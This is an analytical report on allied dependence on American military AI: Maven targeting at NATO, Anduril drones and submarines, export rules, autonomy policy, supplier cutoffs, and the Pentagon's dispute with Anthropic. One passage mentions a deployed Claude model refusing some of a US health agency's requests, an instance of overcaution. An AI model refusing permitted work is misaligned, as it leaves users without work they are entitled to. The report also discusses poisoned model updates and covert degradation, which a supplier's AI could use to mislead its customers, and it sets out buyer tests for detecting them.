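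Lin-Greenberg cites NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo as a precedent. Many members had few precision-guided munitions, and their crews often lacked the training to use them, so a few allies had to carry out most of the campaign.

Maven at NATO headquarters narrows one part of this gap, because officers from poorer countries can use the same software as the Americans. But it does not give their countries more missiles, and faster targeting may make a shortage of weapons matter more. A separate NATO project, which Allied Command Transformation calls Next Generation Targeting, aims to reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priorities. A country with a few dozen suitable missiles would still need its allies to strike nearly all of those 1,000 targets.

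Countries must also share the data that make the software useful. Lin-Greenberg explains that a program learns to recognise a surface-to-air missile site from many images of known sites, and then needs new images in a format it can read. Allies often share finished intelligence reports, which omit technical details about the source. But AI may need large quantities of raw data, which can reveal what a country's sensors can detect and what they miss.

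Governments also worry about how their allies will use shared information. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence provided for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Sharing data also carries a security risk, because an enemy could plant false images in a poorly protected member's network, which could cause errors in systems across the alliance.

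Lin-Greenberg recommends formal agreements on data, common technical standards, and cryptographic methods that let a program analyse several countries' data without revealing each country's contribution. Maven can help enforce such agreements. Lubecke gives the example of a country that supplies an image marked "not for targeting". A tag can keep the image out of the targeting screens so that nobody uses it there by mistake, though the country still has to be willing to supply it.

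### One product or common standards?

Interoperability is the ability of different states' forces and systems to work together. It is a strong argument for buying Maven only if other products cannot provide it, or cannot provide it soon enough.

NATO faced a version of this problem in Afghanistan, where forces from more than three dozen countries arrived with separate computer networks and had no common picture for tasks such as coordinating artillery strikes. NATO drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network to connect the forces, then used it as the basis for a wider programme to link members' networks. Lin-Greenberg considers this a success, but Lubecke, who has to make such connections work, complains that the wider programme has made slow, difficult progress for a decade.

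Both assessments can be true. Countries with different systems managed to exchange information, but agreeing on the details took years. David's team prefers to connect systems in exercises before members sign a formal standard. He describes Maven as a "de facto standard" that members can connect their own software to.

Maven's main job is to connect products from different makers, which also weakens the case for everyone buying it. AFCEA reports that David's team integrated 15 systems in less than a year and added tools from companies in France, Germany, Finland and Britain. NATO itself uses a different product, Systematic's SitaWare, to command its land forces, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability*. Particle's *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption* quotes German Lieutenant General Kai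 Rohrschneider as saying that members may choose other software as long as it connects to NATO's. France, Germany and the Netherlands are pursuing European alternatives.

Connecting two programs requires common technical standards and a shared scheme for what the data mean, which engineers call an ontology. Maven complies with NATO standards 4774 and 4778, which cover the format of security labels and how software attaches them to data. Another company's program can follow the same standards. An ontology lets software identify a "jet" in one army's records and an "air platform" with certain weapons in another's as possibly the same thing. David says that Maven provides an ontology across NATO's systems.

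Control of that scheme then determines how much members depend on Palantir. If NATO publishes it and lets other companies build to it, members can cooperate without buying Maven. If Palantir could change it without the members' agreement, its competitors would have to keep adapting their products. David says that NATO owns its data and controls every software update, which should help, but neither guarantees that a rival product can connect on equal terms.

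Buying the same product doesn't remove all the barriers to sharing data. NATO keeps its Maven on its own servers, members attach their own restrictions to what they share, and American officers still need permission to release secret data to the NATO system. A common product also means that one flaw could affect every headquarters at once. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO keep rehearsed secondary systems for passing information.

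On this evidence, allies can work together without using the same product, but a common product lets them do so sooner. That speed was a good reason for NATO to buy Maven in 2025, when it wanted a working system within months. It is a weaker reason for a national army that can wait a few years and has the money to build and maintain connections between different systems. Next Generation Targeting is designed to link members' own systems, and Allied Command Transformation scheduled trials of it for June, September and October 2026. If those systems can pass targets to one another about as quickly and reliably as Maven's users can, interoperability will no longer be much of a reason to buy from Palantir.

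## Autonomous weapons in allied forces and the rules they carry

Uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines increasingly strike the targets that Maven proposes, and dependent allies get these machines in several ways. Taiwan buys finished drones from the American company Anduril. Australia had Anduril develop an uncrewed submarine with the Australian navy and build it in Sydney. The Netherlands has joined a US Air Force programme for uncrewed combat aircraft. These arrangements give the three governments different amounts of control over the machines, including over when they may fire.

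### Taiwan's finished drones

Taiwan first ordered 291 Altius-600M loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they have a target and then fly into it. Deliveries began in August 2025, 14 months after Washington authorised the sale, and were complete by March 2026, according to *US completes deliveries of suicide drones* (Lo, Wu and Chin, 2026).

The second order is much larger. In August 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry announced a contract for 1,554 Altius-700M attack drones and 478 Altius-600ISR reconnaissance drones, at NT$26.9 billion (roughly US$800 million). Lianhe Zaobao's *台美签署269亿台币发价书 引入超2000架反装甲无人机* reports that deliveries should start in the last quarter of 2026 but will continue until June 2033. If the drones arrive at an even pace, Taiwan will get about 300 a year and have only a third of them by the end of 2028.

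The manufacturer describes the Altius-600M as autonomous, but Taiwan's soldiers still seem to choose its targets. *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026) reports that the drones struck targets at sea for the first time in June 2026, after troops had rehearsed detecting and identifying the threat. (Lariosa writes that Taiwan has already received around 2,000 of the drones, but that figure seems to refer to the second order rather than the first.) The drill is evidence of how Taiwan uses the drone now, but it reveals little about what the software could do if an operator let it search for targets by itself.

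Washington would still be part of the decision if production moved to Taiwan. The American company Kratos developed another strike drone, the Mighty Hornet IV, jointly with Taiwan. In October 2026, Kratos was still seeking US permission for Taiwan to produce the drone, according to *US defense firm planning local drone production* (Wu and Chin, 2026).

### Australia's Ghost Shark

The Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine. Anduril's Australian subsidiary developed three prototypes with the Australian navy and government scientists under a A$140 million contract that began in 2022. In September 2025 the navy awarded Anduril A$1.7 billion to deliver, develop and support a fleet over five years. Manufacturers' Monthly's *Navy awards Aundril $1.7bn Ghost Shark contract* adds that more than 40 Australian companies supply parts or services.

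Australia's government did not disclose how many Ghost Shark underwater drones it had ordered, according to Shephard's *Anduril Australia shows first Ghost Shark for RAN at factory opening*, but Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026) puts the number at several dozen. The navy received the first one in January 2026, according to Sözcü's *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor*.

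In October 2026 Australia announced the vehicles' payloads, which Libertad Digital lists as up to 12 naval mines, Altius drones with up to four kilograms of explosive, and supplies for special forces. The published descriptions cover autonomous navigation but not autonomous target selection. But radio barely penetrates seawater, so operators have difficulty communicating with a submerged vehicle. A navy that wants a person to approve each attack may have to bring the vehicle near the surface or accept a slow acoustic link.

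Naval mines are the oldest of these weapons and may be the most autonomous. A modern mine explodes when a passing ship's sound or magnetic field matches its settings, without anyone approving the individual attack.

Dave Allen of Anduril UK told Shephard that the Australian navy chose the payloads "for their problem, and it's theirs" (*Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?*). Allen is trying to sell a related vehicle to Britain, so he has a reason to stress the customer's control. The factory, the suppliers and some of the engineers are in Australia. But the navy is paying Anduril to keep developing and supporting the fleet, so it will need the company's help for years.

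### The Dutch place in an American programme

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, signed a letter of intent to join the US programme on 16 October 2025. *Autonomous U.S. Air Force program adds Netherlands ministry of defense* (Daigle, 2025) explains that fighter pilots are supposed to control the aircraft from their own cockpits. The aircraft are therefore not fully autonomous weapons under the current plan, even if software does most of the flying.

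The two governments had completed a fuller agreement by April 2026. The Netherlands will contribute prototypes and join experiments at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF partners with Netherlands on CCA development*, which gives no number of aircraft. Ekonomim's *F-35 ekosisteminde yeni dönem* describes Dutch participation as a technology partnership without a commitment to buy.

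The Dutch therefore have early knowledge of the aircraft but no fleet. They may gain some influence over the design, but probably not much, since in 2023 the US Air Force was planning for at least 1,000 aircraft. Their best opportunity may be the software. The partners are working on an open architecture, meaning published interfaces that let one company's autonomy program run on another company's aircraft. If the Dutch obtained the right to install their own program, they could buy an American aircraft and still decide how it behaves.

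Direct purchase was faster than development. Taiwan had all 291 drones about 21 months after Washington authorised the sale, while Australia waited more than three years from the start of development for its first production autonomous submarine. A submarine is much harder to build than a small drone, so the choice between buying and developing explains only part of the difference.

### Permission to sell

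American companies cannot export these weapons without government approval. Taiwan buys the Altius through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government is the seller. The buyer sends a request, the State Department approves it, and for a large sale Congress then has a few weeks to object before the two governments sign a letter of offer and acceptance. The State Department approved Taiwan's second order in December 2025, and the governments had signed the letter by August 2026. Congress can vote to block a sale, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

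In a direct commercial sale, the company deals with the foreign customer but still needs a State Department licence. American controls also follow American technology into products made abroad, so manufacturing in Sydney or Taipei does not by itself avoid them. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved companies and agencies in Australia and Britain trade much defence technology with the United States without individual licences. In May 2026 the three governments promised to widen this arrangement, according to National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026).

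The buyer also accepts conditions on use. The Arms Export Control Act restricts American-supplied weapons to purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. A buyer may not give them to another country without American consent, and American officials can check where they are. These conditions govern who holds a weapon and the broad purposes it may be used for, but not how likely it must be that a boat is hostile before a program attacks it.

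The Missile Technology Control Regime also restricts exports of large drones. It is a voluntary agreement, now with 35 members, to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. This made sense for cruise missiles, but it also made it hard for Washington to sell allies reusable surveillance drones.

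The United States reinterpreted the agreement without waiting for the other members. In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. That November it approved the sale to Taiwan of four MQ-9Bs, large propeller-driven drones that can carry missiles. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review large drones much as it reviews crewed aircraft.

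The second change matters more for an aircraft like the one the Dutch are helping to develop, because a jet meant to keep up with fighters would probably exceed the 2020 speed limit. Neither change matters much for the Altius, whose warhead weighs a few kilograms, or for the Ghost Shark, since the regime does not cover submarines. Allies that benefit could lose that benefit if a later administration reverses a reading that this one adopted alone.

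### Which countries acquire armed drones

Supply only partly explains which countries acquire military drones. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) analysed their spread between 1994 and 2011 and found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than governments that mix features of the two. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated drones.

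Horowitz, Fuhrmann and Joshua Schwartz later extended the data to 2019 in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022) and found that non-democracies became more likely to acquire armed drones after China entered the export market in 2011. This finding, like the Gulf states' purchases from China, suggests that American restrictions did less to keep drones from determined buyers once they could buy elsewhere.

Taiwan fits the finding about threats and Australia fits the one about capacity, but three hand-picked cases can't test either finding. The studies also mainly cover larger aircraft. Loitering munitions are cheaper and easier to operate, so a country's technological capacity may matter less to whether it can get them.

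### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive excludes mines, so it would not cover the Ghost Shark's most autonomous payload even if the American military operated the vessel.

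The directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, says on its website that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised defences that shoot down missiles heading for a ship or base.

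Horowitz, who by 2023 was running the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive, told reporters that the revised version did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

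In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year afterwards (Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Critics disagree about how to change its definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for tightening the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader definition that would also treat the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon. Under that definition, software like Maven could need the same kind of review as an armed drone.

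American targeting doctrine is also changing. A revision approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes future systems and the official meant present ones. For an ally, the yearly review matters at least as much as the current wording. Taiwan, for example, will still be receiving drones in 2033, and the Pentagon may have revised its policy several times by then.

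### A foreign buyer's rules

The directive binds only the Pentagon. It requires foreign sales to go through the department's usual reviews, which protect secret technology, but it does not require buyers to adopt American rules. Taiwan's army, the Australian navy and the Dutch air force therefore each apply their own law and policy.

They apply them to software that the seller largely configured. Anduril or another company typically chooses the images that teach the program to recognise a tank or a landing craft. Its engineers also decide which settings a customer can change. An armed forces lawyer would want to know at least these:

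- which types of object the weapon may attack
- how confident the program must be before it counts an object as one of them
- where and for how long it may search
- what it does if it loses contact with its operator

Suppose a government has a national rule that an autonomous weapon must return to base whenever its radio link fails, but the product offers only "continue" or "crash". The government then has no way to make the weapon follow the rule. It can insist on a change before it signs the contract, which is easier for a country that helped to develop the weapon than for one that buys the finished product.

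Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia and the Netherlands to check whether any new weapon would be lawful. Reviewers need test results, most of which may belong to the company. They also need to know when an update changes how the weapon recognises targets, because their approval of an earlier version may no longer apply. An ally can avoid this problem by refusing the update, but its weapon will then rely on older data.

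A state can forbid its crews to use a weapon's autonomous mode without changing the code, but this works less well for a weapon that must act while out of contact, such as a submarine or a drone under heavy jamming.

### Controlling one another's craft

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021. One part covers nuclear-powered submarines, and the other, Pillar II, covers technologies such as AI and uncrewed craft. Under Pillar II, the three navies run a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play.

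Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems* (2025) reports that the AUKUS partners controlled each other's uncrewed craft over long distances in October 2024. In July 2025, operators in Australia controlled a large British underwater vehicle in Britain, then handed control back. According to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026), the partners and Japan also tested a secure link that summer for launching an aircraft from thousands of kilometres away, and the aircraft then collected targeting data.

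Another exercise began on Australia's east coast in late 2025. More than 200 people tested about 30 systems, and an Australian attack drone called OWL-B struck a target at range, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (February 2026).

The navies tested more than 40 technologies off Southern California from 5 to 25 October 2026, this time with live-fire scenarios. The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* notes that the US Navy did not identify the technologies or say when it would share results. The exercises are good evidence that one navy can take control of another's vehicle, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a war, when an enemy would attack the communications links.

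The same month, Britain announced that its uncrewed submarine XV Excalibur had fired a US-Australian heavyweight torpedo. The Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* calls the firing a first for any uncrewed submarine. The partners also plan to share sensors and other payloads across their underwater fleets from 2027. One attack could then involve a British vehicle, a US-Australian weapon and an Australian operator.

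### Two boats and one contact

In a hypothetical case, two uncrewed boats from different allied countries are protecting a supply ship, and both run the same recognition software. A small craft appears four kilometres from the ship and heads straight for it at 20 metres a second, so it will arrive in 200 seconds. It does not answer the radio. The software on both boats gives a 92 per cent chance that the craft is an uncrewed boat full of explosives.

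Country A has authorised its boat in advance to fire at a contact that comes within three kilometres of the ship, if the software's confidence score is at least 90 per cent. Country B requires an officer to confirm every target, which takes 60 seconds.

| | Country A's boat | Country B's boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio link works** | May fire after 50 seconds, with the contact 3,000 metres from the ship | May fire after 60 seconds, with the contact 2,800 metres away |
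| **Enemy jams the link** | May fire after 50 seconds | Must hold fire |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the two rules can make little difference until communications fail. Neither is plainly better. If the software's confidence is accurate, about eight in every hundred contacts like this one are something else, perhaps a fishing boat with a broken radio, and an officer with a camera image might recognise some of them. Country B's rule protects those crews but leaves the supply ship exposed whenever an enemy can jam the link.

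A commander who knows both rules can plan around them. Country A's boat could cover the side where jamming is likely, while B's boat tracks contacts and passes on its data. But A's boat might use B's data to fire, and B's government would have helped with an attack that its own boat could not make for legal or political reasons. B could mark its data as not for targeting, as some NATO members do in Maven, although that would make its boat much less useful.

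Allies have managed similar differences in rules before. Britain and Australia have banned anti-personnel landmines and the United States has not, so British and Australian forces can serve with Americans but may not lay the mines themselves. That works because people usually know who is laying a mine. When one navy can take control of another's boat mid-mission, the allies have to decide whether the owner's rule or the operator's applies.

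Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), an opinion piece by the researcher Burak Oktenli, proposes that each ally publish a standard profile of what its autonomous weapons may attack, when they need human approval, and how to recall them. Oktenli also wants a common procedure for halting any ally's weapons, partly because the United States could face the consequences of an attack it did not order. He acknowledges that the AUKUS navies are already working on shared control software, but argues that this does not give commanders a clear statement of each country's rules.

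The common halt procedure seems sensible if the allies can keep an enemy from using it. Publishing the profiles is riskier. Oktenli himself warns that adversaries could look for provocations that one ally's machines would respond to and another's would not, and public profiles would make these much easier to find. The allies could exchange the profiles in secret, though an enemy might still infer some of their contents by watching the machines.

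The safest default for a borrowed boat would be to load both countries' rules and let it fire only when both permit the shot. In the example, an officer from country B who had taken over A's boat would then have to confirm the target. The boat would not fire at all under jamming, so the supply ship would need its own gun.

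## How a supplier can limit, degrade or withdraw a system

Even when an ally has settled exactly when its weapons may fire, they can stop working properly because the supplier no longer provides something they need. A cutoff is the withdrawal, restriction or deliberate degradation of a supplied system or service. A supplier can impose one by refusing updates, stopping a data feed or calling its engineers home, as well as through the kill switch people often picture, a hidden command that turns the product off from abroad. The supplier's government can also forbid it to serve the customer at all.

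### What the supplier can hold back

An AI-enabled military system depends on at least eight things, which different organisations control. The times in the table are rough estimates for a buyer that has made no preparations.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | How soon the buyer feels the loss | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | The designer, the factory and the governments that license exports | Months or years, as hardware fails or demand grows | Its stock of spares, but hardly what is inside a chip |
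| **Cloud** | The cloud company | Seconds to hours | Where the servers are, who holds the encryption keys, and whether a copy elsewhere works |
| **Model** | The developer if access is remote, the buyer if it holds the weights | Seconds for remote access; for a local copy, only as it becomes outdated | Speed and accuracy on the buyer's own tests |
| **Training and mission data** | The supplier or the patron's armed forces | Minutes for live images, months for target libraries | Whether it can add its own data without help |
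| **Updates** | The supplier | Months, or days if an enemy finds a security flaw | How a new version behaves before installation |
| **Communications** | The satellite or network operator | Seconds | Whether units can switch to another link |
| **Specialist staff** | The supplier | Days to months | Whether its own people can run the system alone |
| **Legal permission** | The supplier's government, and the supplier through its licence | As soon as companies comply | The contract and current licences, but not future decisions |

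A chip embargo mostly affects a country's next system, because the country keeps the chips it already owns. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, writes that geopolitics as well as commerce decided which countries got Nvidia's newest chips first in late 2025. South Korea's national AI model runs on Nvidia chips, which the project leases from Korean cloud companies. If Seoul lost its place in the queue for new chips, it could still use its current model but would struggle to train a better one.

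Customers can lose cloud services faster, sometimes without the supplier intending it. During the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A second data centre protects a customer against that kind of loss, but if the same company runs both, it can still close the customer's account.

Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier could slow a remote model's answers, make them less accurate or substitute an older version, and deny doing so. Gupta suggests that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike, but that seems unlikely for a targeting program whose users take minutes to approve a target. The delay could matter for a weapon that steers itself in its last seconds of flight, but few designers would make such a weapon depend on a distant server. Lower accuracy is a more serious danger than delay because staff may not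 notice it.

A buyer can run its own tests for degradation. Suppose an image-recognition service is normally right 95 per cent of the time, and the buyer gives it 500 new images a day whose contents the buyer already knows. The service should get about 475 right, and chance will usually change that number by only about five. A drop to 90 per cent would mean 25 fewer correct answers a day, which the buyer would notice on the first day. A drop to 94 per cent would mean only five fewer, which could look like chance on any one day, but after 30 days there would be about 150 extra errors, far more than chance would explain. The test images have to look like the buyer's ordinary work, or a dishonest supplier could treat them better than the rest. The scores also can't show whether the supplier degraded the service deliberately or just released a poor update.

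### Palantir's assurance about Maven

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Reuters on 21 October 2026 that the company's software had "no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off remotely. Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026) reports that he was trying to calm European customers after disruptions to Ukraine's Starshield satellite service. He added that customers could run the software without Palantir. According to The Vanguard USA, any Palantir staff a customer wanted to help would be citizens of that customer's country with the required security clearance.

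It is plausible that the supplier could not shut Maven down remotely, since NATO runs it on its own servers and, by Colonel David's account, controls every update. According to a weaker source, ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), Amazon's cloud hosts the Maven Smart System, though it is unclear whether this applies to NATO's installation. If it did, NATO would need an assurance from Amazon too.

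Mosley is selling the product, so a careful buyer would want to check his claims. The buyer could disconnect a copy from every outside network for a month, send Palantir's staff home, and set the clock past the licence's expiry date. If the program kept working, the buyer would know that the program did not need regular contact with Palantir or a renewed licence key. The test could miss a hidden command that did not run during that month, so the buyer would also need to inspect the code.

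Even a perfect result would leave four other kinds of cutoff:

- **Refused updates.** The applications that NATO's staff have built within Maven would survive a break with Palantir. But Palantir's engineers supply the software and system models underneath, according to AFCEA, and NATO would have to find and repair security flaws there without the people who wrote the code.
- **Lost data feeds.** NATO can own every server that runs Maven and still depend on American satellites for much of what appears on the map.
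- **Export orders.** Washington could forbid Palantir to provide updates or technical help, whatever the company had promised. The delivered copy would probably keep running.
- **Withdrawn staff.** Using local citizens reduces the worry that engineers will spy for Washington, but Palantir can tell an employee of any nationality to stop work.

Mosley's claim that customers have "full operational control" is therefore much stronger for the day after a quarrel than for the year after it.

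### Two fighter jets

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, some German commentators suggested that it could remotely disable the F-35, the American stealth fighter. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has produced public evidence to the contrary.

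Foreign operators of the F-35 depend on the United States for data, spare parts and software. The jet's computers compare the signals they pick up with a mission data file, a library of the radars and other threats in the region where it will fly. Foreign customers get these files from laboratories at an American air base in Florida, though Britain and Australia have their own staff there. Spare parts and maintenance software come through an American-run network. A squadron that lost all this could still fly the next day, but it would have fewer working jets as the months passed, and its pilots would get worse warnings whenever an enemy changed its radars. Israel negotiated the right to install its own electronics and software, so a customer with enough influence can get better terms.

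Gupta writes that France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment of the Rafale jets it sold to India. Since delivery, India has therefore needed French permission for any substantial modification, including adding its own weapons. France has this influence without withdrawing anything, and India would feel it mainly when it wanted the jet to do something new. France is not India's patron, so buying from a country outside one's alliance does not remove the problem.

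Gupta argues that AI targeting systems reproduce this dependence at every layer at once. The comparison needs adjusting because source code is less useful for understanding a neural network than a radar program. An AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. If the licence allows it, a buyer that holds the weights can retrain the model on its own images without asking anyone. But nobody can inspect billions of weights and reliably find everything the developer trained the model to do or refuse.

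### The home government's power over its companies

Export law is the most direct of these powers, because a company that wants to keep serving its customer has to obey anyway. American rules on weapons cover help with using and repairing them as well as the original sale, so an order can stop support for a system that the customer has already paid for. (An export order of June 2026 showed that frontier models are not exempt from this kind of risk.)

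A government can often restrict a company's service to allies just by asking the company. During the 2026 war, Planet Labs, an American satellite company, announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely because the White House had asked it to. It planned to release some images case by case, such as for urgent missions. An allied army that bought those images would have lost a data feed without any court or licensing office being involved.

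The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data the companies control, even if the servers are abroad. Gupta cites a 2025 Canadian white paper warning that keeping data at home no longer guarantees control over it. The law usually requires a warrant or other legal process, and it gives the authorities no power to shut a service down. A customer can encrypt its files and keep the only key. This works well for storage but much less well for a remote AI model, which normally has to decrypt the data to analyse it.

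Buying from Chinese suppliers would not solve this problem. Gupta points out that China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the security services on demand.

A government that buys from a company can also put heavy pressure on it, as the Pentagon did in its quarrel with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

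American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in the second. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply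 chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. Many civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours or days, while the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove it. The military went on using Anthropic's models in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposted CNBC's reporting. The difference in timing gives some idea of how much harder a model is to replace once an organisation has built it into other systems.

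The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no reason to suspect Anthropic of that. She concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The evidence included an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

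On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to disrupt its use. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*) and that the law did not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

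Lin's ruling permanently blocks one designation, while the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

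Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions in Lin's account, but Michael may have been describing the stricter terms for ordinary commercial customers.

### What the dispute means for foreign buyers

The Pentagon first told Lin's court that Anthropic might turn Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic replied that once it had delivered a model to a Pentagon system, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users asked it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. An ally that installs a model on its own closed network in the same way can probably expect the same protection.

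When an ally uses the commercial version of Claude through the ordinary online service, the developer can close its account, and safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time can sometimes intervene. Two governments that both use Claude could therefore have very different exposure to a cutoff, depending on how they access it.

A local copy of a model keeps the limits that training put into it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this. A foreign army might need similar help when the developer was unwilling to give it or Washington had forbidden it.

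The government later argued in Lin's court that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude. Each new Claude model completely replaces the old one, unlike the small patches ordinary software receives, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. Lin observed that many defence software companies could try to put something harmful in an update. A foreign buyer has this worry about any supplier, and may have fewer people to test new versions.

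American pressure could also remove limits that an ally wants to keep. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow any lawful use. Within hours of breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI. A developer that wants Pentagon business has a reason to build models that refuse less. An ally that objects to autonomous killing should therefore put the restriction in its own software and orders rather than rely on the developer's policy.

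The designation may directly affect companies outside the United States. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises businesses that do American government work, inside or outside the country, to find out where they use Anthropic's products. Businesses need not remove those products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But if a European company sold the same targeting program to the Pentagon and its own defence ministry, it might find it cheaper to remove Claude for both customers than to maintain two versions. The ministry would then lose the model even though no one had ordered it to stop using it.

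The evidence is mixed for Gupta's view that the dispute is a sign that the American AI industry and the American military are effectively becoming a single system. The government's actions ended Anthropic's Pentagon work, but as of late November the company had kept its two restrictions and had just gone public at a value of almost $2 trillion. Gupta is more persuasive about what foreign customers lack. Anthropic had American lawyers, constitutional rights and a sympathetic judge, yet it waited six months for a final ruling in one court and then lost in another. Even with the same rights, a foreign army at war could easily be defeated before a court heard its case.

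### Contracts that forbid withdrawal

Israel tried to protect itself by contract. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 deal worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms would stop the companies from shutting down services because of a boycott. In October 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the deal also bars the companies from suspending Israel's access if it breaks their terms of service.

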